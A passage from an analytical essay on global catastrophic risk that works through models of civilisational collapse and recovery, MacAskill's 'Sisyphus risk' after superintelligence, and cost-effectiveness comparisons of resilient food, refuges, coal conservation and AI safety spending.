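These estimates of the loss include only the next attempt. In the model, though, a failed attempt means another collapse, after which people might rebuild again. If they always did, the chance that every later attempt failed would be less than one in a thousand at a friction of 1.4 and an annual risk of 0.1%, and the loss from the first collapse would fall from 0.12 units to less than 0.001. If one failure in five were final, because everyone died or the survivors stayed stuck, the loss would be about 0.03.

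At a friction of 16, further attempts would hardly reduce the cost, which would stay at about 0.85. The third civilisation would need more than 30,000 years to become secure, and at the same annual risk it would have almost no chance of lasting that long. So Arepo's argument is strong if friction is high, but if friction is low, it depends on the chance that some later collapse is final.

### How high the annual risk is

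The annual risk matters as much as friction does. Arepo took two estimates of it, 0.1% and 0.3%, from published forecasts and derived a third, 1.6%, from the Cold War's near misses. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. In the same crisis, Vasily Arkhipov was the only one of three commanding officers on a Soviet submarine to oppose launching a nuclear weapon. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to report an apparent American missile attack, which turned out to be a false alarm.

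Arepo takes the lower of Kennedy's odds, gives each officer on the submarine a one in three chance of refusing, and puts the chance that Petrov's alarm would have led to war at one in four. The chance of getting through all three is

2/3 × (1 − (2/3)³) × 3/4 = 35%

Spread over 80 years, that is a risk of 1.3% a year. He raises it to 1.6% to allow for other near misses and other kinds of catastrophe. At that rate, our own chance of getting through the next 40 years is 52%, and a collapse would mean a loss of 0.72 units even without friction.

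This probably overestimates the risk of collapse. Kennedy may already have allowed for accidents like the one on the submarine, in which case the calculation counts part of the danger twice. A nuclear war in 1962 would also have involved much smaller arsenals than one in 1983, and neither would necessarily have caused civilisation to collapse everywhere.

Applying the same annual risk to a slower civilisation is also a problem, because only some dangers build up with time. Every year that missiles stand ready, for example, brings another chance of a false alarm. Other dangers come with particular steps, such as building the first AI system that people can't control, and taking sixteen times as long to reach such a step doesn't make it sixteen times as dangerous. If a friction of 16 also cut the annual risk to a sixteenth, the rebuilt civilisation would have the same 89% chance as one with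 no friction. Charlie Guthmann, a commenter on the essay, suggested that scarcity might make collapse less likely by forcing people to live more sustainably, or that leftover nuclear weapons might make it more likely. Arepo replied that it was probably fine to treat the two factors as independent to begin with.

### Dickens's objections

In a November 2025 comment on the essay, Michael Dickens argued that the apple tree illustrated the wrong point. Bare lower branches make it harder to rebuild the ladders, but people who have rebuilt them can reach as high as before. He thought the parable therefore supported the claim that recovery is hard, whereas Arepo wanted to show that flourishing is hard even after recovery. Arepo conceded this and said he might look for a better illustration.

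Dickens also thought the essay treated two separate arguments as one. The first is that depleted resources make it harder to regain a given level of technology, and the second is that a high risk of catastrophe could keep setting civilisation back before it achieved interstellar travel. Either could be true without the other, and a single collapse might use up enough resources to rule out interstellar travel. Arepo wasn't sure he followed the objection, but said the second argument was closer to his main thesis and that depletion could slow people down either before or after recovery.

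The objection seems right. The table separates the two effects, since any loss at a friction of 1 comes from repeating the danger and the rest comes from depletion. But there is less reason to expect depletion to slow a civilisation *after* recovery than to slow the recovery itself, because a society that had regained today's technology without easy coal would already have found another way to power itself.

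Finally, Dickens pointed out that converting collapses into units of extinction doesn't show that they matter about as much as extinction. That depends on the numbers, and he doubted they would support the claim. Arepo agreed that somebody should model the comparison but thought this would be extremely hard. He offered a rough calculation that combined an annual risk of 1–2% with a drop of at least 10% in the chance of flourishing. Over 10 to 20 years, those figures imply an expected loss of about 0.01 to 0.03 units. With the 0.1% annual risk from his most favourable case and a friction of 1.4, the loss would be only 0.001 to 0.002 units.

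### A simulation of repeated collapse

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, also modelled civilisations that collapse and recover. They simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years, including an authoritarian state short of resources, a deregulated "Wild West" and an egalitarian golden age. In the model, technology improves each year and the stock of resources shrinks. Civilisation collapses when the stock runs out or a random hazard strikes. It loses some of its technology and lies dormant for a few decades before part of the original stock returns and growth resumes.

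Each of the ten futures was simulated 200 times. Civilisation was active for between 38% and 100% of the time, depending on the future. Seven futures collapsed in every run, and the authoritarian state collapsed an average of nearly ten times per run. The two that never collapsed were the golden age and one in which people live in harmony with nature and machines.

We can reproduce the lowest figure by hand. In a future called "Living with the Land", civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It lies dormant for 100 years, then recovers with a tenth of its original stock, which lasts 24 years. This cycle of 100 dormant years and 24 active ones repeats until the thousand years are up, so civilisation is active for 384 years, or 38% of the time.

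The result follows almost entirely from those starting numbers. Blanco and colleagues chose values for how deep each collapse is, how long it lasts and how much returns afterwards by reasoning about types of government, and they state that the values are "not based on empirical observation". The golden age could not have collapsed, because they set its resource use and exposure to hazards to zero. They conclude that the fate of a civilisation is "less a matter of luck than of design", but this conclusion also reflects the values they chose.

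They also varied the inputs one at a time. In most of the futures that collapsed, the outcome depended mainly on how fast people used resources and how much of the stock returned after a collapse. Hazards mattered most in one future where the hazard rate was set especially high. These results help explain how the model works and suggest which real quantities would be worth measuring.

Every collapse in the simulation ends after a set delay, so its results are not evidence about whether a civilisation might stay stuck. The simulation also leaves out anything like Arepo's friction, because each recovery restores the same fraction of the original stock, however many collapses have gone before. Time spent active is a poor guide to how bad a collapse is on the total view. A civilisation that was active for 38% of a thousand years and then became secure would lose very little, while one that was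 active throughout and then destroyed itself would lose nearly everything.

### A setback after superintelligence

Arepo accepts that his argument is irrelevant if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) arrives within little more than a decade, drives us extinct if it goes wrong, and solves all our other problems if it goes well. MacAskill has questioned the last condition, arguing that civilisation could survive the arrival of *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and then be destroyed by a later disaster. People would then have to develop advanced AI again and solve *alignment* again, which means making sure that such systems do what people intend.

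MacAskill made the argument in a draft that he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum for comments. He said he had used AI wherever he could and had gone from the basic idea to the draft in about a day. The algebra is simple enough to check independently. One commenter noticed that the draft sometimes ended the first passage with the arrival of advanced AI, and sometimes only once the world had reached lasting security, after which a setback would be much less likely. MacAskill agreed, and said that the relevant moment is when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence. He added that concepts drifting in this way was among the things he found most annoying about writing with AI.

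A *catastrophic setback*, in his terms, returns civilisation to the technology it had at least a hundred years earlier. *Sisyphus risk* is the extra existential risk that comes from the possibility of such setbacks. Let p be the chance that a passage through the time of perils ends in existential catastrophe, and let q be the chance of a setback if it doesn't. If there can be only one setback, and the second passage is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

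p + (1 − p) × q × p

When p and q are both 10%, the chance of a setback adds 0.9 percentage points to existential risk. MacAskill also tries Ord's estimate that existential risk this century is one in six, or about 17%. With that estimate, a 10% chance of a setback adds 1.4 points.

The effect on particular dangers can be larger. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that a nuclear war after superintelligence causes a setback, and the second passage carries a 10% existential risk, nuclear war contributes another 0.5 percentage points. The total is then about 0.6%, six times Ord's estimate. The 5% is MacAskill's illustrative assumption.

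Setbacks could also happen more than once. Every passage then ends in existential catastrophe, with probability p; in a setback, with probability (1 − p)q; or in security, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). After a setback people are back where they started, so they face the same overall risk, E, as before:

E = p + (1 − p)q × E

Collecting the terms in E gives

E = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)q)

When p and q are both 10%, E is 11%. If p stays at 10% but q is 50%, E rises to 18%, because civilisation goes through the time of perils nearly twice on average.

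This assumes that survivors always recover. If each setback instead had a 10% chance of leaving them permanently stuck, and we counted that as an existential catastrophe, the 11% would rise to 11.9%. With these numbers, the possibility of getting stuck adds about as much risk as a second passage does.

### When preventing setbacks matters more

MacAskill uses the formula to ask whether we would gain more by lowering p or q. A small cut in p reduces E in proportion to 1 − q, and an equally small cut in q reduces it in proportion to p(1 − p). Cutting q therefore matters more only if

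p(1 − p) > 1 − q

When p and q are both 10%, taking one percentage point off p does ten times as much good as taking one off q, because p applies to every passage, whereas q matters only by causing extra ones. Taking a point off q does more good only if q is above 91% when p is 10%, or above 75% when p is 50%.

However, equal cuts in percentage points may not be equally difficult. If we could instead reduce either risk by the same proportion, cutting q would matter more whenever q was above 1/(2 − p), which is 53% when p is 10%. This threshold is much lower than 91%, but still far above the values of q that MacAskill uses in his main examples.

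MacAskill also considers whether the second passage might be more dangerous than the first. Survivors might be poorer and worse governed, but they might also have learned caution from the catastrophe. He thinks our society is on track to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar, so he expects a second attempt to go worse. If the first passage carries a 5% risk, the second carries a 20% risk, and a setback has a 10% chance, then Sisyphus risk is about 2 percentage points, which is 40% of the original risk.

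Some people would reply that an aligned superintelligence would prevent pandemics and wars, so q would be close to zero. MacAskill thinks this overestimates how quickly such systems would make the world safe. Several rival powers might control them, and AI could make biological weapons cheaper before anyone had built adequate defences. One commenter suggested that a pandemic, at least, would do less damage to a civilisation with capable robots, which don't catch diseases or need farms, in which case the 10% figure would be too high.

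### Chance and ignorance

The main objection to Sisyphus risk is that surviving a danger once may show that it was never very dangerous. A commenter on the draft illustrated this with two coins. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Each has a 50% chance of landing tails on the first toss. If both land heads, the fair coin could still land tails on the second toss, but the other coin never will.

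Alignment might resemble the second coin. Perhaps the methods people will naturally try either work or don't, and a 10% risk only reflects our ignorance about which. If people survived the first passage, they would know that the methods work, and a second passage would carry no risk from this source.

Most real risks are probably somewhere in between. Let the true risk of a passage be θ, and let p be our average estimate of it. The chance of surviving one passage and failing the next is then

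p(1 − p) − (variance of θ)

Sisyphus risk is smaller when more of our uncertainty is about the true risk itself, because the variance is larger. Suppose we think there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 91%. The average is still 10%. But if humanity survives the first passage, the 91% figure becomes very unlikely, and the risk of a second passage is only 1.9%. With a 10% chance of a setback, Sisyphus risk falls from 0.9 percentage points to less than 0.2.

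MacAskill accepted the point, but replied that it also reduces the value of work on alignment today. If the risk is near zero or near certain whatever we do, such work achieves little the first time through either. He added that the outcome of engineered pandemics seems to depend more on chance, so they become relatively more important. Another commenter objected that a world where alignment was sure to succeed would still deserve attention, because other catastrophes would then be the main obstacle to a good future.

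The objection is also limited, because a successful first passage is better evidence about how hard the problem is than about the people who will attempt it next. If we succeeded because of a few careful institutions or a lucky order of discoveries, the survivors' descendants might fail at the same problem.

The same reasoning makes the outlook worse in Arepo's model, because the people rebuilding have already failed once. Suppose we think the annual risk of collapse is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.6%. If civilisation then collapsed within 40 years, we should be 92% confident that the higher figure was right. Before the collapse, we would have given a civilisation a 52% chance of getting through a new 120-year passage with no friction. Afterwards, we should give it only about 20%. Most of that fall reflects what the collapse reveals about the risk rather than damage it causes. Greaves's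 definition of existential catastrophe also relies on this distinction.

### What survivors would know about alignment

The second passage would be safer if people still knew how the first civilisation had aligned its AI. MacAskill expects them to lose most of this knowledge. Solid-state drives may start losing data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep it longer, but their moving parts fail, and a file is useless without a machine that can run it. Much of the skill is also in the heads of a few researchers. Millions of people know how to farm, so some would probably survive a disaster that killed 99% of the population, but the same disaster could easily kill nearly everyone who understood alignment.

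Several commenters were more hopeful. One pointed out that people can copy digital files almost for free, so the information can outlast any one drive as long as someone keeps making drives. Another thought the most important ideas would fit into a small book. A third expected historians and investors to work hard to recover the old civilisation's secrets, because anyone who knew which technologies were about to matter could make a fortune. Even if they recovered no technical details, they would probably learn that an earlier civilisation had built advanced AI, and might govern AI differently as a result.

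Which side is right depends largely on how long recovery takes. After a century, some computers might still work, and acid-free paper and microfilm can last for centuries. If recovery took 10,000 years, hardly any original records would survive, and the knowledge would last only if people kept recopying texts about machines they had never seen.

Which knowledge survives also matters. The worst outcome might be for survivors to have detailed instructions for building powerful AI but none for controlling it. But researchers already use some of the same training methods to make AI systems capable and to make them behave well, so people who rediscovered how to do the first might well rediscover how to do the second. In that case, losing today's papers on alignment would do less harm than MacAskill fears.

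### Whose values would shape the future

A civilisation could recover, get through the time of perils and still create a less valuable future than we would have. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people can greatly change the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk. It contends that focusing only on that risk would make sense if the likely futures were all either extremely good or comparatively worthless. If there are many futures in between, it matters a great deal who recovers and what they care about.

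We can add this to Arepo's scale by multiplying the chance of flourishing after a collapse by v, the value of the new civilisation's future as a share of the value ours would have had. At an annual risk of 0.1% and a friction of 1.4, the loss from the collapse is 0.12 units if v is 1 and 0.30 units if v is 0.8. If v is 1.2, the collapse would slightly improve the long-term future, by 0.05 units, though billions of people would still have died in it. Changing the value of the new civilisation's future by a fifth therefore affects the result more than this amount of friction does.

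MacAskill leans towards thinking v is below 1. The world today is unusually liberal and democratic, so if history ran again from a lower level of technology, the result would probably be closer to the average and therefore worse. He also suggests that a single authoritarian world government might prevent some catastrophes that free, competing states would not. If so, the civilisations that collapse would tend to be the freer ones, so a collapse would be more likely to destroy a good society than a bad one.

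On the other hand, a collapse could free people from institutions that persist only because whoever abandoned them first would lose out, and the survivors could learn from how our institutions failed. It could also bring down a dictatorship that would otherwise have lasted for millions of years. MacAskill doesn't think there is a very strong case that values would be worse after a collapse, and he acknowledges obvious reasons why someone might be biased towards that view.

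## What the answers imply for priorities

If a collapse costs 0.2 units of extinction, preventing five collapses does as much for the long-term future as preventing one extinction. So people who disagree about whether survivors would be trapped can still use the same rule for spending money, with different numbers in it. Let e be the amount by which a project lowers the chance of extinction, c the amount by which it lowers the chance of collapse, and u the cost of a collapse in units of extinction. The best project is the one with the highest value of

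(e + u × c) ÷ cost in dollars

The number u covers both the chance that survivors never recover and the poorer prospects of a civilisation that does recover. A 5% chance of never recovering would make u at least 0.05.

### A worked case

A hazard might have a 0.3% chance each year of causing a collapse and a 0.003% chance of causing extinction. If u is 0.05, the collapses do as much long-term damage as a 0.015% annual chance of extinction. That is five times the hazard's own chance of causing extinction, so most of the long-term benefit of preventing it comes from avoiding collapses that leave survivors. But if AI carries an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century, the collapse risk is only 15% as important as the AI risk.

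Collapse is a hundred times as likely here as extinction from the same hazard, so it matters more whenever u is above 0.01. Collapse would matter more than AI if u were above a third, if the chance of collapse were above 2% a year, or if the risk from AI were below 0.015%.

The ranking could flip even with the original figures if the collapse risk were much cheaper to reduce. A common assumption about diminishing returns is that the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. If two problems were otherwise equally tractable, the next dollar would then do fifteen times as much good on a problem that is 15% as important but has received a hundredth of the money.

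The 0.3% figure matches the annual chance of full-scale nuclear war that *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) takes from the literature. However, the paper gives such a war only about a 20% chance of causing mass starvation in the United States by blocking sunlight. If civilisation collapsed only in those cases, the chance of collapse would be 0.06% a year, and the collapse risk would be 3% as important as AI. The war may also be less likely than 0.3% a year. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) puts its chance at around 3% over a century, or 0.03% a year, though it also cites an estimate by Rodriguez of 0.38% a year for a war between the United States and Russia.

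People disagree even more about how much of the future a nuclear war would destroy. Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale war this century and a 0.1% existential risk from it imply a loss of about 0.02 units from such a war, not counting any other dangers it made worse. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) uses two much higher figures. Sandberg's own estimate was 7%, and the average answer in a survey of researchers on global catastrophes was 42%. Only a quarter of the 32 people who received the survey replied, and two of the respondents had co-written the paper. The paper also mentions a 30% estimate by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that ranks global problems.

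| Estimate of what a nuclear war would cost | Units of extinction | Importance relative to AI, if war has a 0.3% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by Ord's figures | 0.02 | 6% |
| Sandberg | 0.07 | 21% |
| 80,000 Hours | 0.30 | 90% |
| Survey of researchers | 0.42 | 126% |

The estimates vary too widely for us to rank the risks with this rule, but it shows that the ranking depends more on how bad a war would be than on any subtle detail about AI.

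### Extinction first, or nearly equal

The case for prioritising extinction over collapse is that the survivors of a collapse would probably recover. If recovery is 95% likely and a rebuilt civilisation would do as well as ours, a percentage point of extinction risk matters twenty times as much as a percentage point of collapse risk. People who hold this view also tend to think AI is the most likely cause of extinction, so they would spend most of the money on reducing risks from AI.

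Others think the two kinds of risk deserve nearly equal effort. They may believe that u is close to 1, which requires survivors to be almost certain to stay stuck, or a rebuilt civilisation to have terrible prospects. Alexandrie and Eden reached a similar conclusion from the claim that lost population might never return. Or they may believe that u is small, but that collapse is so much more likely than extinction that it deserves similar effort.

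This second version is easier to defend. Writing for the charity evaluator GiveWell (2015), Nick Beckstead judged that every risk he knew of, except possibly advanced AI, was much more likely to cause a global catastrophe short of extinction than extinction itself. He thought most people who favoured working almost entirely on extinction would agree. He also guessed that recovery was significantly more likely than not, though he was highly uncertain. Most of the catastrophes he had in mind presumably wouldn't cause civilisation to collapse, so his comparison overstates the chance of collapse. Still, it's hard to see how extinction could be the main long-term worry about nuclear war unless u is tiny.

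AI is the difficult case because the people most worried about it expect many of the bad outcomes to leave no survivors, or survivors with no control over the future. Even if collapse and extinction matter about equally within each of the other hazards, it could still make sense to spend more on AI than on all the others combined.

### A case that leaves out future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) to get a total risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. An American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, about ten times the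 chance of dying in a car accident.

They propose a package of measures for the United States, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a population of 330 million, and at least a 5/9 chance that any given American dies in a catastrophe, this saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies already put a dollar value on saving a life when they assess regulations. At $7 million each, the lowest figure used by the Department of Transportation, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the benefit comes only at the end of the decade and discount it at 7% a year:

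$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher value per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumed size of the risk reduction, which rests mainly on the claim that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. The package would still break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.062 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total estimated risk. If someone leaves out AI because they doubt it could kill 5 billion people, the package would have to remove about a thirteenth of the risk from war and pandemics to break even, which seems achievable but harder.

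A safer argument for the proposed pandemic measures doesn't rely on forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another pandemic that bad by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

None of these calculations includes u. If we count only people alive now, a collapse that kills 5 billion of 8 billion people is about 60% as bad as extinction, whatever happens to the survivors' descendants. In the worked case, the hazard's collapse risk would then be nearly twice as important as the extinction risk from AI. Concern for present people therefore gives collapse a higher priority than many views focused on the far future do.

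Shulman and Thornley think people who care about the far future should support ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics rather than a policy built on the overwhelming importance of future lives. In principle, such a policy could demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. They also expect spending beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports to achieve much less, because the best measures would already have funding and because measures overlap. For example, if there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity's future, the total risk is 1%. Halving the first chance cuts that risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the second cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

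This reassurance is weakest for measures that would mainly help people rebuild, since such measures save few lives now and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley propose also counting what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on these measures.

### If advanced AI arrives soon

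Some people regard all of this as beside the point because they expect advanced AI to settle humanity's future before a collapse is likely. The objection needs the three assumptions that Arepo named, and a fourth:

1. Advanced AI will arrive soon.
2. If it goes badly, nobody will be left who could recover.
3. If it goes well, it will quickly end the danger from wars and pandemics.
4. A catastrophe before it arrives would not affect how well it goes.

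Forecasters disagree widely about the first. In July 2026, the forecast on the site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. Ord gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120. These last two forecasts are several years old, and Shulman and Thornley note that AI has progressed faster than almost anyone expected, so the forecasts' age probably explains some of the disagreement.

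At a 0.3% annual risk, the chance of collapse is 1.8% in the six years to 2032 and about 9.4% by 2059. If u is 0.05, these are equivalent to extinction risks of 0.09% and 0.47%. If AI poses a 10% existential risk whenever it arrives, the collapse risks are about 1% and 5% as important. Short timelines therefore greatly weaken the long-term case for preventing collapse, because the risk from AI stays the same while there is less time for a collapse to happen.

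The other assumptions are harder to accept. An AI disaster might bring down communications or trigger a nuclear war without killing everyone, and the survivors' recovery could then depend on food and working equipment. If AI went well but did not quickly make the world safe, humanity would still face Sisyphus risk. At 0.3% a year, each extra decade would add about 3 percentage points to the chance of collapse.

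A nuclear war in 2029 might change AI development too. Shulman and Thornley point out that a war could make humanity more vulnerable to other existential catastrophes and change the societies that go on to shape the future. It could also delay AI, which might be good if people used the time well. The direction of the overall effect is uncertain, but it would be surprising if there were none.

Even if all four assumptions were correct, they would not weaken the case based on present people. Someone who expects a safe and powerful AI in 2032 has an especially strong reason to want to be alive then.

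### What each intervention changes

The long-term loss from a hazard is roughly the chance that it strikes, times the chance that civilisation then collapses, times u. Different interventions lower different factors.

| Intervention | What it mainly changes | Benefit to people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing nuclear war and pandemics | Chance that disaster strikes | Very large |
| Resilient food | Chance that disaster leads to famine and collapse | Large |
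| Refuges | Chance that anyone survives | Small |
| Stored knowledge | Speed and chance of recovery | Small |
| Leaving accessible coal unburned | Whether recovery is possible | Mostly through the climate |

Because the factors multiply, reducing one makes reducing the others less valuable. If diplomats halved the chance of nuclear war, a food plan for nuclear winter would be worth half as much.

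Preventing nuclear war avoids the deaths as well as the collapse, but people have worked on it for decades. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that billions of dollars a year are spent on preventing it, compared with less than $1 million spent directly on resilient food by the time they wrote.

### Resilient food

Resilient foods, which people could produce with little sunlight, include mushrooms grown on wood, bacteria that feed on natural gas, seaweed, and crops in simple greenhouses in the tropics. The world stores roughly half a year's food. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would starve if smoke blocked the sun for five years and nobody gave aid or migrated. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive, and doing so quickly would take food from people who are already hungry.

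They compared research and planning for these foods with AI safety research, using two versions of a model that drew 32,000 samples from ranges of uncertain inputs. In the version based partly on the survey, the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient food did six times as much good on average as a dollar spent on AI safety, and had about an 84% probability of doing more good. In Sandberg's version, it did three times as much good on average and had a 93% probability of doing more.

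We can check the survey version roughly by multiplying its average inputs for nuclear war. These are a 0.6% annual chance of war, 20 years before the preparations go out of date, a 42% loss of the future if war occurs, and a 30% reduction in that loss:

0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30 = 1.5%

So about $100 million would save 1.5% of the value of the long-term future, or 0.01 percentage points for less than $1 million. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) very roughly estimates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. Either resilient food is extremely cost-effective or some of the inputs are too optimistic. The 42% seems the most likely to be too high. If we replaced it with 5%, and reduced the survey's estimate for smaller food shortages in proportion, the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient food would do about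 30% less good than a dollar spent on AI safety.

Early AI would also reduce resilient food's advantage over AI safety. Sandberg assumed that the preparations would last about 75 years. If AI made them obsolete after six, resilient food would go from three times as good as AI safety to about a quarter as good. In the survey version, it would go from six times as good to a little under twice as good.

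Some of the other assumptions favour AI safety, though. The comparison assumes that people have already spent $3 billion on AI safety. After $30 billion, the next dollar would do about a tenth as much under the model's assumption about diminishing returns. But the model puts the expected loss from AI at only about 5% of the long-term future, half of Ord's estimate. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge very large uncertainty about the model itself, and conclude that both causes deserve more money. That conclusion is much safer than the ranking, particularly given their ties to research on resilient food.

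A food plan might also make leaders less afraid of nuclear war. Mikhail Gorbachev said that studies of nuclear winter were one reason he reduced the Soviet arsenal. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that after the perceived death toll of a nuclear war rose roughly tenfold, the world's arsenals fell by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which lowered the potential damage by perhaps 10%. They infer that complacency would cancel about 1% of the benefit of resilient food, and they used 4% in the survey version to be cautious. One historical episode is weak evidence, but the effect would have to be many times larger to make the plan harmful.

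### Refuges and stored knowledge

A refuge is a place with enough people, supplies and tools to survive a catastrophe and start rebuilding. It prevents extinction only if the catastrophe kills everyone outside and spares the people inside. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* argues that such catastrophes are hard to imagine, and *Islands as refuges for surviving* cites earlier work that found most catastrophes either too small or too large for refuges to matter. A bunker would probably not stop a hostile AI, and most nuclear wars would leave millions of survivors outside it.

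*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* is more favourable, and suggests that space missions with other purposes could share the high cost of refuges beyond the Earth. Refuges could also help after a collapse that left many survivors. An extra thousand people would hardly matter among 8 million survivors, but they might if they had practised making steel and vaccines.

Suppose a government spent $1.65 billion a year on refuges for ten years, and the refuges turned a tenth of the extinctions in the worked case into collapses. That would lower the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points, at a cost of about $55 billion per hundredth of a percentage point. The cost is not absurd, but a tenth is an optimistic guess, and hardly anyone alive today would benefit.

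Archives would be far cheaper. The software company GitHub has stored copies of its users' code in an Arctic vault on film designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. Survivors would need to find the vault, and they could not do much with the code. They would get more use from a plain manual on how to treat diarrhoea, make soap, breed crops and cut a screw, with many copies kept where people already live.

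### Coal and the pace of progress

Leaving accessible coal in the ground is the most direct way to stop survivors from being trapped. If using it up lowers the chance of recovery from 95% to 90%, roughly as MacAskill's estimates suggest, then u, the chance that survivors never recover, rises from 0.05 to 0.10, which is as bad for the long-term future as doubling the chance of collapse.

The reserve could be small. Ten billion tonnes of coal could supply Britain's 1850 output for two centuries, and the world now mines almost that much in a year. Governments could protect shallow seams close to rivers and let companies mine deeper ones. But every later government would have to leave the shallow seams alone, for the benefit of people who might never exist. A broader move away from fossil fuels would protect more coal and also limit warming. Shulman and Thornley think this is too expensive for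 any one country to justify by its own interests but worthwhile for a group of countries that agree to share the cost.

Conserving resources can conflict with making faster progress. If people become secure sooner, they spend fewer years at risk of collapse. At 0.3% a year, the chance of collapse is 11.3% over 40 years and 5.8% over 20. With the coal gone and u at 0.10, reaching security in 20 years instead of 40 would do as much good as cutting extinction risk by 0.55 percentage points. Protecting the coal but still taking 40 years would do as much good as cutting it by 0.57 points.

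Those figures assume that faster progress doesn't make each year more dangerous. If it doubled the annual risk, it would gain nothing, and if the main danger lies in particular steps, such as building advanced AI, rushing could leave people less prepared for them. Faster growth needn't use more coal in total. An economy that burned 12 billion tonnes a year for 20 years would use less than one that burned 8 billion a year for 40. But if civilisation collapsed after ten years, the faster economy would have left 40 billion tonnes less behind. Conserving coal matters only if civilisation collapses, which is when speed helps least. Clean energy and better vaccines are attractive partly because we can pursue them without choosing between speed and conservation.

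### What the escape argument implies for spending

If the escape argument is right, u is lower, and someone who cares mainly about the far future should move money from preventing collapse to preventing extinction. In the worked case, if the argument persuades them that recovery is 99% likely rather than 90%, collapse matters no more than extinction from the same hazard, and only 3% as much as AI. The argument is no reason to spend less on saving the billions of people a collapse would kill, because their deaths would be just as bad even if their distant descendants prospered.

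Helping survivors is most valuable if they have a moderate chance of escaping without help. At a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, doubling the chance of escape per thousand years from 0.1% to 0.2% would raise the overall chance of escape from 47% to 64%. Doubling it from 0.01% to 0.02% would raise the overall chance only from 8% to 15%, and doubling it from 1% to 2% would raise it only from 90% to 95%. Help should also suit what survivors lack. If recovery is otherwise impossible, a coal reserve can make it possible, but a library can't. If survivors have the materials but no reason to make sacrifices for their descendants, the most useful manual would start with techniques whose benefits outweigh the effort within a season.

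Even so, help for survivors has to be much cheaper than prevention to compete. In the worked case, raising the chance of recovery from 90% to 91% does as much for the long-term future as cutting the chance of collapse by a tenth. But that cut also saves an expected 1.5 million lives a year if a collapse would kill 5 billion people.
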